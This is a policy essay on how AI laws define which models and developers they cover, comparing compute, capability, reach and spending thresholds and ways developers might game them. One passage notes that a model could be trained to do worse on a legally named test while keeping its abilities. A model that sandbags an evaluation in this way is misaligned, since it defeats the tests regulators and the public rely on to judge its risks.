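Inference compute has become more important since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that such a model performs better on many tasks when it has more time to think. Its training compute is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do with a large inference budget for each question. But operators choose that budget after release and can change it from one question to the next. An operator's total inference compute would also be a misleading measure, since a popular homework helper could use far more than a small group planning a cyberattack.

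The number of users is a suitable measure for harms that grow with reach. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks. The measure is less suitable for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because a single user may be enough to cause the harm. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a reply to critics of compute cutoffs, adds that nobody knows how many users a model will have until after its release, when it may be too late.

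### The case for compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of compute cutoffs, but it calls compute a very crude proxy for risk. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to go with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring more risk. If, for illustration, each of these relationships had a correlation of 0.8 and the errors in the three relationships were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.51, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

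Heim and Koessler still prefer compute as a starting point because it does well on the second and third questions. A developer can estimate it before training, and a data-centre company can confirm it without seeing the model's design or data. They recommend matching the duty to the quality of the measure. Regulators can use compute to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models, since those duties are relatively light. They should use the test results to decide on more burdensome restrictions.

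A compute cutoff also spares small developers, but this advantage shrinks with time. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million. They cite research showing that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, the same training would cost about $19 million in 2028.

Without a filter, developers would have to test every new model for dangerous capabilities. Suppose companies release 1,000 models a year, ten of them dangerous, and a full set of tests costs $500,000 per model. Testing them all would cost $500 million. A filter that selected 50 models, including eight of the dangerous ones, would reduce the cost to $25 million but miss two. Whether the saving is worth it depends on how much damage those two could do.

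### The case against it

Cohere, which sells language models and so has a stake in the rules, published one of the main critiques, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). The paper draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, then the head of Cohere's research lab. It argues that better data, later fine-tuning and new designs can all improve a model without a matching increase in training compute. One of its examples is Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters but outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion.

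The example is weaker than it seems, because training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. By the usual formula, the smaller model would have used as much compute as the larger one if its developer had trained it on 22.5 times as much text. Cohere's point about risk is stronger. A model of any size can do damage if it is trained on harmful data or used carelessly in a hospital.

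Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that developers already want to use less compute because it is an expense. This incentive undermines a compute cutoff, and the cutoff strengthens it by giving developers another reason to use less. US law regulates banks partly by how much capital they hold, but banks generally want to grow.

Heim and Koessler distinguish using less compute from evasion. If a developer keeps the same method and uses less compute, the model will be weaker and presumably less dangerous. If a better method gives the same capabilities with less compute, that is ordinary progress. The distinction matters when judging a company's motives, but it does not help a regulator much, because a model that reaches a dangerous capability with half the compute is just as dangerous whether its developer wanted to save money or avoid the law.

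*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* gives a better answer, which is that new dangers should appear first in the models trained with the most compute, even if smaller models catch up later. The Llama example doesn't contradict this, because it compares a new small model with an older large one. A filter that catches each danger when it first appears gives governments time to prepare for its spread to smaller models.

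This argument has become weaker since 2024. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1's release, and the small models probably stayed below 10^26 operations. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes how regulators could anticipate ever larger initial training runs by tracking chips and electricity, and could roughly predict how capable the resulting models would be. Regulators lose both abilities when progress no longer depends on such runs.

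The strongest evidence comes from Sam McCandlish, who disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 stayed below 10^26 operations. They included some that advanced the frontier, which a first filter is supposed to catch.

That is a serious problem for the American cutoff, but not a reason to stop counting compute. A lower cutoff such as the EU's would catch more of the leading models, but would also cover many ordinary ones. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed cutoff can miss new leading models while covering more and more unremarkable ones. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, worries about both errors and sees no strong technical basis for the current figures.

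The count is also getting harder to define. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the initial training run, because later training usually used about 1% as much compute. The highest figure they knew of, excluding a small robotics model, was 14%. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan cited estimates that later training made up 10 to 20% of the total. They also ask whether a developer should count a failed run twice after restarting it, and what would happen if models kept learning while in use. Such a model would have no final total, and its count could cross the cutoff long after release.

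Compute remains useful for deciding who must report and test, since a mistake there does relatively little harm, but it is a poor basis for deciding which models are safe to release.

### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a cutoff based on what a model can do in tests, regardless of what its developer used to train it. The main AI companies have written such thresholds into their own safety policies. OpenAI's April 2025 policy, for example, had two levels for biological and chemical weapons. A model reached "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known threat, and "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. The policy required safeguards before release for "High" models, and also during development for "Critical" ones.

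These thresholds are descriptions, so a company needs several steps to get from a test result to a decision:

1. It describes a capability that would make a serious harm much more likely.
2. It chooses tests that stand in for that capability, such as expert questions, practical tasks or trials in which people attempt part of the work with and without the model.
3. It decides which results would be a warning.
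4. It runs the tests during development and before release.
5. Staff weigh the results together with other evidence, and managers decide whether to add safeguards, delay the model or release it.

A test score is only a proxy for a model's capability, which is itself a proxy for the harm the model could cause. Even so, a test of whether a model can plan a cyberattack is much more directly related to that harm than the number of operations used to train it.

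The *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require parts of this process. Large developers would have to publish the thresholds they use, assess every frontier model against them, and review the results before releasing a model or using it internally. They would also have to bring in a third party to assess the risk of crossing a threshold. The government would set minimum requirements for the developers' policies, but developers would still identify the thresholds.

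A company that sets its own cutoff can also change it, but a shipowner can't change the 500 GT threshold. The advocacy group ARI, which wants binding federal rules, contends that within two years all three leading developers weakened or sidestepped their safety promises.

### The EU's moving standard

The EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A developer whose model passes the compute cutoff can therefore try to avoid the extra duties by showing that it is less capable than those models.

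The Act also lists criteria for classifying models below the cutoff. They include the number of parameters, the data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its reach. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

A relative standard updates itself as technology improves, but a developer can't know before training how its model will compare with rivals that don't exist yet. Relative standards also don't measure danger directly. If the five best models could all help someone build a weapon and a much better one appeared, the five would look less advanced but be no safer. Cohere's proposal to regulate models that score in the top percentiles on regularly updated tests has the same weakness. Some models would always be in the top group, even if none was dangerous, and a dangerous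 model could fall outside it.

### Why results are uncertain near the line

Chance affects scores on any test with a limited number of questions. Suppose a threshold is 50% correct on a 200-question test, and a model would get 52% right over an unlimited supply of similar questions. That model would score below 50% about a quarter of the time. If the developer ran three such tests with fresh questions and reported only the lowest score, the reported score would be below 50% about 60% of the time. Halving the typical error due to chance takes four times as many questions.

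Trials with people are usually smaller, and their results are less certain. In a hypothetical trial, 8 of 20 people complete a task with the model's help and 5 of 20 with an ordinary internet search. Even if the model made no difference, the group using it would be ahead by three or more about one time in five by chance.

A model's test results also depend on how much effort testers make. A model that solves a hard task on 5% of its attempts has about a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, and more than a 99% chance in a hundred. The same model could therefore fall below a threshold if testers allow one attempt and above it if they allow a hundred. Tools, instructions and extra fine-tuning can also raise the result.

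The choice of test can matter even more. A model may do well on written questions about laboratory work but poorly at guiding someone through it. If a law named a particular test, a developer could train a model to do worse on that test while keeping most of its abilities intact. Heim and Koessler consider a benchmark score easier to manipulate in this way than training compute.

A score can understate what a model can do, so a result just below the line is weak evidence of safety. One remedy is to act at a lower score. If the developer in the 200-question example added safeguards at 45% instead of 50%, a model whose true rate is exactly 50% would go without them only about 7% of the time, although some weaker models would get safeguards they do not need. Anthropic was similarly cautious in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the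 model had crossed the threshold, although it had not determined that it had.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a more basic problem, which is that a developer has a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one brings new legal duties. This could be the most harmful way to lower a measurement, because the public and governments rely heavily on developers to find out what their models can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous properties may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure.

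The remedy is to base the testing requirement on something other than test results, such as the amount of compute or the size of the company, and use the results only to decide what happens next. A developer then can't avoid the duty to test by remaining ignorant. It may still choose easy tests or make little effort, so independent testers need enough access and time to test more thoroughly.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

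Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House science office, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan would make coverage depend mainly on the developer. Their sample law would cover a company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

Some risks arguably do not come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a research secret, let an employee sabotage its safety systems, or combine two models that are harmless separately but dangerous together. US law treats banks similarly because their products can become risky when the company manages them badly. It regulates medicines mainly one product at a time, since a drug changes little after it leaves the factory.

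Developers also adjust their models constantly, so lawmakers struggle to define when a model is new. A rule for the whole company could require regular reports on any dangerous capabilities it had found, with an extra report before a major decision, without anyone having to decide whether an update counted as a new model. The group of covered companies would probably also change more slowly than the technology. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten US firms are at the frontier.

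A company's research spending is a better guide to what it may build than its revenue, though revenue is easier to check. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product has no revenue. The June draft in Congress already has this gap. It would require a company to have more than $50 million in yearly revenue, counted with its affiliates, to be a frontier developer at all, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists this revenue test among the draft's departures from the state laws.

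The July bill adds spending to the test. To be a "large" developer, a company must have trained or begun training a model above the compute cutoff and, over the previous 36 months, earned more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A second tier begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion but had no revenue would not fall into either tier.

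The three-year period makes the spending test harder to avoid. If the limit were yearly, a company could stay under it by moving a large purchase from December to January. The same delay hardly changes a three-year total that the company must recalculate every month.

However, the bill counts money spent on security and evaluation as development spending. A company just under the threshold could stay under it by testing less, much as a shipowner can reduce a ship's tonnage by shrinking the crew's cabins. Excluding safety work would remove that incentive but encourage companies to label other research as safety work. The US Coast Guard faced the same choice when owners asked it to exempt safety features from tonnage.

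### Could a company split itself up?

A company that spends $1.8 billion a year could try to split into two that spend $900 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with such schemes. Courts can disregard a company's separate legal identity when its owners abuse it, and bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies. Labour law can treat connected businesses as one employer, and banking regulators look at who controls whom. The federal bills also add affiliates' figures together. A sudden split would also be easy to notice because there are so few companies at the frontier.

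This answer is convincing for subsidiaries under common control, but less so for deals between separate companies. Suppose a developer needs computing worth $1.2 billion, and a cloud company with a small stake in it offers a $300 million discount. If the law counts the price paid, the developer has spent only $900 million, although it has trained the same models. A developer could also license a model from a partner and pay only for further work on it. Lawmakers could count computing at market prices and include jointly developed models, but officials would then need to examine contracts as well as accounts.

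A spending test also misses small companies that build dangerous models cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would not be adequate if dangerous capabilities spread well beyond the largest developers, and that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. A test based on compute or capabilities could catch some of these models, so it makes sense to use more than one measure.

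When a law sets several limits, its reach depends on whether a developer must exceed all of them or only one. The first US chip rule required a licence only for chips that met two conditions, and Nvidia avoided it by lowering one figure. The U.S. House of Representatives bill likewise requires a developer to exceed all of its limits on compute, revenue and spending. A company that spent $20 billion but kept every model at or below 10^26 operations would not be a frontier developer under the bill. If exceeding any one limit were enough, that company would be covered, but so would a large firm with high revenue and no advanced model. A law could avoid both results by covering any developer that exceeds either the compute or the spending limit, and using revenue only to decide how heavy that developer's duties should be.

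## Alternatives to a sharp cutoff

Even with a better measure, costs jump at the cutoff. Lawmakers can reduce bunching just below it by making the jump smaller, or by making it less certain that staying below the cutoff brings an exemption.

### Duties that rise in steps or on a slope

Suppose that developers want to train models with between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, and that the full set of duties costs a developer $4 million. Under a lump-sum rule, every developer who trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP pays the full amount. Under a sloped rule, the cost is zero at 10^24 FLOP and rises by $2 million for each tenfold increase in compute, reaching $4 million at 10^26 FLOP.

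Half of the 100 developers want to use less than 10^25 FLOP, and the developers are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale of compute. If nobody changed plans, either rule would cost them $200 million in total. Fifty developers would pay $4 million each under the lump sum, while all 100 would pay an average of $2 million under the slope.

A developer that uses less compute than it wants gets a worse model. In this example, the developer's loss is $100 million × *d*², where *d* is the size of the cut in powers of ten. Cutting compute to a tenth (*d* = 1) costs the developer $100 million, and halving it (*d* ≈ 0.3) costs about $9 million.

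Under the lump sum, a developer comes down to 10^25 if 100*d*² is less than 4, that is, if *d* is less than 0.2. That includes every developer that wants between 10^25 and 1.58 × 10^25. Under the slope, a cut of *d* saves the developer $2*d* million and loses it $100*d*² million. The developer gains most at *d* = 0.01, a cut of 2.3%.

| Compute the developer wants | Under the lump sum | Under the slope |
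|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | No change, pays nothing | Cuts 2.3%, pays $1.4 million |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | Cuts 17%, pays nothing | Cuts 2.3%, pays $2.1 million |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | Cuts 33%, pays nothing | Cuts 2.3%, pays $2.3 million |
| 2 × 10^25 | No change, pays $4 million | Cuts 2.3%, pays $2.6 million |
| 8 × 10^25 | No change, pays $4 million | Cuts 2.3%, pays $3.8 million |

With the lump sum, ten developers change their plans, all moving to 10^25, and together lose about $13 million because their models are worse. With the sloped charge, nearly every developer changes plans, but so slightly that the total loss is about $1 million. The only cluster would be at 10^24, where the charge begins, and would probably contain at most one developer.

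Steps fall between the two. If the same $4 million came in four steps of $1 million, spaced evenly over the range, about five developers would gather below each step, or 20 in all. That is twice as many as under the lump sum, but none would cut compute by more than 21%, and their total loss would be smaller, at about $7 million.

Many duties, however, are hard to scale with size. A company either publishes a safety framework or does not. Fees, hours of outside testing and the frequency of reports are easier to scale. The EU's carbon market charges ships for each tonne of emissions, but only ships above 5,000 GT, so the charge jumps from zero to a large sum at that threshold. The AI laws in force impose duties in steps rather than on a sliding scale.

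A slope also moves some of the cost to smaller developers. Training costs roughly $10 million per 10^25 FLOP, so the developer in the first row spends about $5 million on training, and duties of $1.4 million add 28%. For the developer in the last row, duties add about 5%. If lawmakers made the cost of duties proportional to compute, the first developer would pay only about $160,000, but the total across all developers would fall by more than half unless the largest paid more than $4 million each.

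### Port dues and the limits of a slope

Measurement gaming continues even without a cutoff. When ports charge dues by gross tonnage (GT), for example, shipowners still save money by leaving out space that earns no revenue.

The designer of a small container ship could leave out a 30-cubic-metre crew cabin, which adds about 8 GT under the 1969 formula. At Antwerp's 2011 rate of €0.5592 per GT, the cabin costs the owner about €4.60 each time the port charges the ship. At that rate, 200 charges a year come to €920, or €23,000 over 25 years. A 500 GT cutoff would affect the designer's decision only if the cabin pushed the ship past the cutoff.

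The same thing would happen with compute. Suppose each developer in the example could pay $50,000 to restructure its training so that 10% of its operations no longer counted. Under the lump sum, about 11 of the 100 would do it, all of them not far above 10^25. Under the slope, leaving out 10% would save almost any developer about $92,000, so nearly all 100 would do it. The slope makes gaming less valuable for the few developers near the line but worthwhile for many others.

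Ports have tried to correct for this by adjusting their rates or by measuring something else. The International Transport Workers' Federation study reports that Antwerp charged ships that carry vehicles €0.4579 per GT, 18% less than the lowest container rate. These ships have large enclosed decks, so GT exaggerates their size compared with that of a container ship carrying much of its cargo in the open. Other ports changed what they measured:

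- **Outside dimensions.** French ports multiplied a ship's length by its breadth and its depth below the waterline. A larger cabin inside the same hull adds nothing.
- **Net tonnage.** Helsinki charged by cargo capacity, so crew space was free, but so was cargo on deck.
- **Cargo.** Croatia and Slovenia based their fees on the goods that a ship loaded and unloaded, so the design of the ship did not affect the fee.

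According to Baumler's study, charging by dimensions never endangered the ports' income. But so few ports used these methods that their effect on ship design is unknown. A designer has little reason to change a ship for one port if most others still charge by GT.

### A low cutoff for reports and a high one for heavy duties

Lawmakers can also set a low cutoff for reporting and a higher one for more expensive duties. Developers above the low cutoff would tell the government what they are training, and only those above the higher one would need audits, safety plans or permits. Because reporting is cheap, few developers would shrink a model to avoid it. In the example above, if reporting cost $40,000, only developers within 5% of the lower cutoff would do so.

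This leaves the jump at the higher cutoff unchanged, but it gives officials a list of the models just below that cutoff, which they need to see bunching. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes proposals to monitor compute below the main threshold to reveal developers who split up their training or have another company do part of it.

The same article describes a proposed US law, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, with two such levels. Developers of models trained with less compute would register them in advance and run benchmark tests. Developers of models trained with more compute would submit a safety plan and need a permit before training or release. Other proposals add a ceiling above which nobody could train a model without an exception.

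A lower cutoff can also serve as a safety margin, because developers can improve a model after its main training run. The article cites methods that improve capabilities as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. If lawmakers worried about what a 10^26 FLOP model could do, a margin of that size would put the cutoff between about 3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The drawback is the paperwork. The article counts more than 200 models above 10^23 FLOP, compared with two in 2017. Reports on all of them would take up officials' time and burden developers whose models have shown no extreme risks. The EU has accepted similar paperwork in shipping, where it extended emissions monitoring to some ships from 400 GT but kept the threshold for the carbon charge at 5,000 GT.

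### The EU's presumption and power to designate

The EU's AI Act lets a developer contest the presumption that applies above 10^25, and lets the European Commission designate models below that line. The European Commission's *Article 52*, an official copy of the text, gives the procedure:

1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will.
2. With that notification, it may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception.
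3. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model keeps its status.
4. The Commission may designate a model below the line on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.
5. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.
6. The Commission publishes a list of the models that it treats as having systemic risk.

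A developer that notifies before training has to base its rebuttal on a prediction of what the model will be able to do. *Recital 112*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's explanatory text, notes that developers allocate compute well in advance, so they can know early that a model will cross the threshold. But *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, says that the rebuttal has to rest on the model's capabilities.

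The Commission uses a list of criteria to designate models. Prighter's *Annex XIII* shows that officials can consider the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training as well as the FLOP count. This makes it harder to game the measurement, because a developer that leaves operations out of the count still pays for the electricity they use. The list also covers the kinds of input and output a model handles, such as text.

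Designation weakens bunching too, but only if developers think it likely. The incentive to stay below the line is the expected cost above it minus the expected cost below it:

expected jump = (1 − *q*) × *F* − *p* × *F*

Here *F* is the cost of the duties, *q* is the chance that a developer above the line wins a rebuttal, and *p* is the chance that the Commission designates a model just below it. In the lump-sum example, a 50% chance of designation with no chance of a rebuttal would reduce the cluster from ten developers to seven, and adding a 25% chance of a successful rebuttal would reduce it to five. If designation is rare, the line works almost like an ordinary cutoff.

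As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of the Commission designating a model below 10^25 or accepting a rebuttal. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was an obvious candidate for designation. An official quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons said that DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute, and that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, could designate models based on their capabilities. The official said only that the office was consulting experts on what to do in each case.

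The European Commission has designated ChatGPT under a different law, the Digital Services Act, as a very large online search engine, a status that depends on the number of users (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

With AI models, the European Commission has so far preferred to talk to developers. Its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls "technical compliance dialogues" the Commission's first tool of choice, and says that it may use its formal powers if these are not enough. The Commission also has limited capacity. According to Stan, the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, while Kumar and Manning forecast 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of the year. Even if everyone in the unit examined models full time, there would be about one person for every two models, not counting models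 below that threshold.

The number of companies above the line also matters. The independent experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for AI developers wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act site. They reasoned that the Act targets models that match the most advanced ones. As more ordinary models pass 10^25, the Commission will have to accept more rebuttals, raise the line or apply the duties to companies the drafters did not have in mind.

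### Criteria joined by "and" or by "or"

When a law joins its limits with "and", it covers only companies that exceed all of them, so a company can escape by getting below whichever limit is cheapest to avoid, as Nvidia did under the first chip rule. If the law uses "or", the company has to get below all of them. Suppose staying under a compute limit would cost a developer $10 million in lost performance, and staying under a user limit would cost $3 million. Escaping the law would then cost $3 million under "and" and $13 million under "or".

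Joining criteria with "or" weakens both bunching and measurement gaming. Canada's limits on the length and volume of fishing boats work this way. Similarly, under Article 51 of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a model has systemic risk if it meets "any" of the listed conditions.

Joining criteria with "or" is also useful when they reflect different dangers, such as a model's capabilities and its reach. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the EU, proposes a way to measure reach, so that the EU could cover a widely used but biased model whatever its training compute. The drawback of using "or" is that developers must track more figures, and the law will cover some models that are large by one measure but not dangerous.

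A rule that requires a model to meet two thresholds is easier to escape than one that requires either, but it can spare developers with few resources. California's vetoed 2024 bill, Senate Bill 1047, would have covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the compute also cost more than $100 million. As computing became cheaper, the cost test would have raised the amount of compute needed for coverage without any vote or official decision. By Heim and Koessler's estimates of falling prices, $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024 and about 5.3 × 10^26 in 2028.

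Letting the cutoff rise as chip prices fall makes sense if its purpose is to keep duties away from small companies. It is harder to justify if the purpose is to cover dangerous models, because cheaper chips do not make the same model any safer.

### Rules against avoidance

A law can also require officials to disregard arrangements that people make to avoid a duty. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and federal law makes it a crime to split up a deposit to avoid the report. Britain has had a broader rule for taxes since 2013. The tax authority can cancel the benefit of a scheme if nobody could reasonably regard the scheme as a reasonable course of action.

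These rules work best against attempts to game the measurement. Suppose a company has two affiliates train models with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each and then merges the results into one. Neither training run crosses 10^25 FLOP if the law counts them separately, but the total is 1.2 × 10^25 if it counts connected work together. The November rule on AI chips already takes a similar approach to data centres that work as a unified whole.

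The tonnage opening shows how a detailed rule differs from a broad one. Under the detailed American regulations, a hole of the right size exempts the space behind it from the ship's tonnage, even if the hole has no other purpose. A broad rule against avoidance would let the surveyor count that space if the hole's only purpose was to reduce tonnage.

Rules that disregard artificial arrangements are much harder to apply to real bunching. A ship that truly measures 499 GT contains no such arrangement, and neither does a model whose developer stopped training it early. Officials could try to prove that the developer stopped because of the law, but the developer could reply that more training was not worth the money, and nobody could then say how large the model should have been.

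The main drawback of a general rule against avoidance is uncertainty. An ordinary decision to rent computing from a partner may look like avoidance, so honest companies will need legal advice too. Lawmakers can reduce this uncertainty by listing the most concerning arrangements, such as splitting work among affiliates, and keeping the general rule for blatant cases. Companies trying to avoid regulation will then look for unlisted arrangements, but the general rule makes these riskier to use.

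*The role of compute thresholds* warns that data centres could relocate to countries with weaker rules, a problem that needs a separate solution. The AI Act addresses it by applying to models on the EU market wherever their developers trained them.

### Keeping the cutoff up to date

The 1969 tonnage convention shows how hard it can be to change a measure. It has no tacit amendment procedure, under which a change takes effect on a set date unless enough governments object, so a change can stall because governments do nothing. IMO uses tacit amendment for its main safety convention.

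As of 2012, governments had never amended the tonnage convention, according to the International Transport Workers' Federation study. The United States had never gone more than 28 years without amending its older national rules. Governments agreed on five sets of interpretations of the convention between 1979 and 1994. IMO also recommended a reduced tonnage for container ships with open holds, and Antwerp based its dues on that figure. Neither the interpretations nor the recommendation changed the tonnage formula. Baumler concluded that governments should change the amendment procedure before looking for an ideal measure.

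AI lawmakers have given officials more room, though none of them had used it by the dates shown.

| Rule | How the cutoff can change | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission adopts a "delegated act", which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object | Still 10^25 in the text of 27 July 2026 |
| California SB 53 | A state department makes yearly recommendations, and the legislature decides | The duty begins in January 2027 |
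| US Executive Order 14110 | The Secretary of Commerce could update the figure | Revoked in January 2025, with the reporting rule still a proposal |

The EU procedure resembles tacit amendment because a change takes effect unless Parliament or governments object, normally within three months. The Act says the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, although the Commission decides when that is the case.

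A quick procedure is not enough, because someone has to decide to use it, and the Commission has been slow to do so. Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 that the Commission would brief governments that September on plans for an update, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported one. In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still had not committed to a change.

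A fixed timetable for reviews may help. *The role of compute thresholds* cites a survey that found US agencies were more likely to review a rule if they had a clear interval for doing so. California's yearly duty to make recommendations sets such an interval, but a recommendation changes nothing until the legislature acts. US agencies can move faster when Congress lets them issue a rule first and take comments afterwards, as the government did with the November chip rule.

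Officials also have to decide which way to move the line. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, recommend using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, with regular reviews. They advise against using it to track a fixed level of capability, because training keeps getting more efficient. The two aims lead in opposite directions:

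- **Following the leading models.** If their training compute grows fourfold a year, a cutoff of 10^25 in 2023 should rise to 6.4 × 10^26 after three years.
- **Following a fixed capability.** If better methods do the work of a doubling in compute every nine months, the same cutoff should fall to about 6 × 10^23.

After three years, the two figures differ by a factor of about 1,000. The growth rates are rough, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that frontier compute has recently grown more slowly, but the direction of the disagreement does not depend on the exact rates. France and Germany want a higher EU cutoff, while Anthropic wants a lower American one.

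Some researchers would account for better training methods automatically by measuring "effective compute". Much as prices are adjusted for inflation, this measure converts the compute used to train a model into the amount needed for the same performance with a base year's methods. If the efficiency of methods doubles every nine months, 10^24 FLOP in 2026 would count as 1.6 × 10^25 in 2023 terms. However, there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute. Developers and officials would first have to choose a test of performance, and developers could then dispute the choice. The adjustment also ignores improvements in safeguards, which might justify a higher cutoff.

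An expected update to the cutoff discourages bunching less in AI than in shipping, because a developer may replace a model before the next yearly review. Bunching can also move to the new cutoff, as it did among Japanese cars. Regular updates are therefore useful in AI mainly because they keep the cutoff covering the right models.

### Objections, and when a plain cutoff is better

With a plain cutoff, a developer, its rivals and an official all reach the same answer about whether a rule applies. Most of the alternatives are less certain. Someone planning a training run wants to know what duties will follow, and an investor may not want to depend on how an official reads a list of criteria. Giving officials discretion also encourages lobbying, and they may treat similar companies differently.

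The EU partly addresses this with a published list that lets outsiders compare cases and a right to a reassessment that lets providers challenge a designation with new evidence. But a model may be out of date after the six-month wait, so developers would benefit more from a ruling before training starts.

Lawmakers could also give officials discretion only within a band around the line. In the example with 100 developers, suppose those below 5 × 10^24 were always exempt, those above 2 × 10^25 always had duties, and officials decided the cases in between. Seventy developers would know their status in advance. Developers would still have a reason to stay under each edge of the band, but one just over the lower edge would face only a chance of duties, so it would gain less by shrinking its model than under a sharp cutoff.

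Alternatives to a sharp cutoff can burden small developers more than large ones. Large companies already employ lawyers who can write a rebuttal or interpret a general rule against avoidance. A university or start-up may prefer a figure it can check quickly, even if the figure measures danger poorly. Officials can reduce the burden by keeping forms short and exempting models far below the threshold, but every extra criterion makes this harder.

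Whether an alternative is better than a sharp cutoff depends largely on what the duty costs. In the example, duties of $4 million led ten developers to shrink their models, while a $40,000 report would lead about one to do so. For that report, a slope or a designation procedure could easily cost more to run than the bunching it prevented. A plain cutoff is also better when the regulator has too few staff to judge individual cases, because a power that nobody expects officials to use adds uncertainty without changing many plans.

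A sharp cutoff can be the better choice even for expensive duties if the measure is hard to game and a lower figure means less danger. The 12-passenger limit for ships meets both conditions. Training compute only partly meets them, because a developer can make up for using less compute with private data or better methods.
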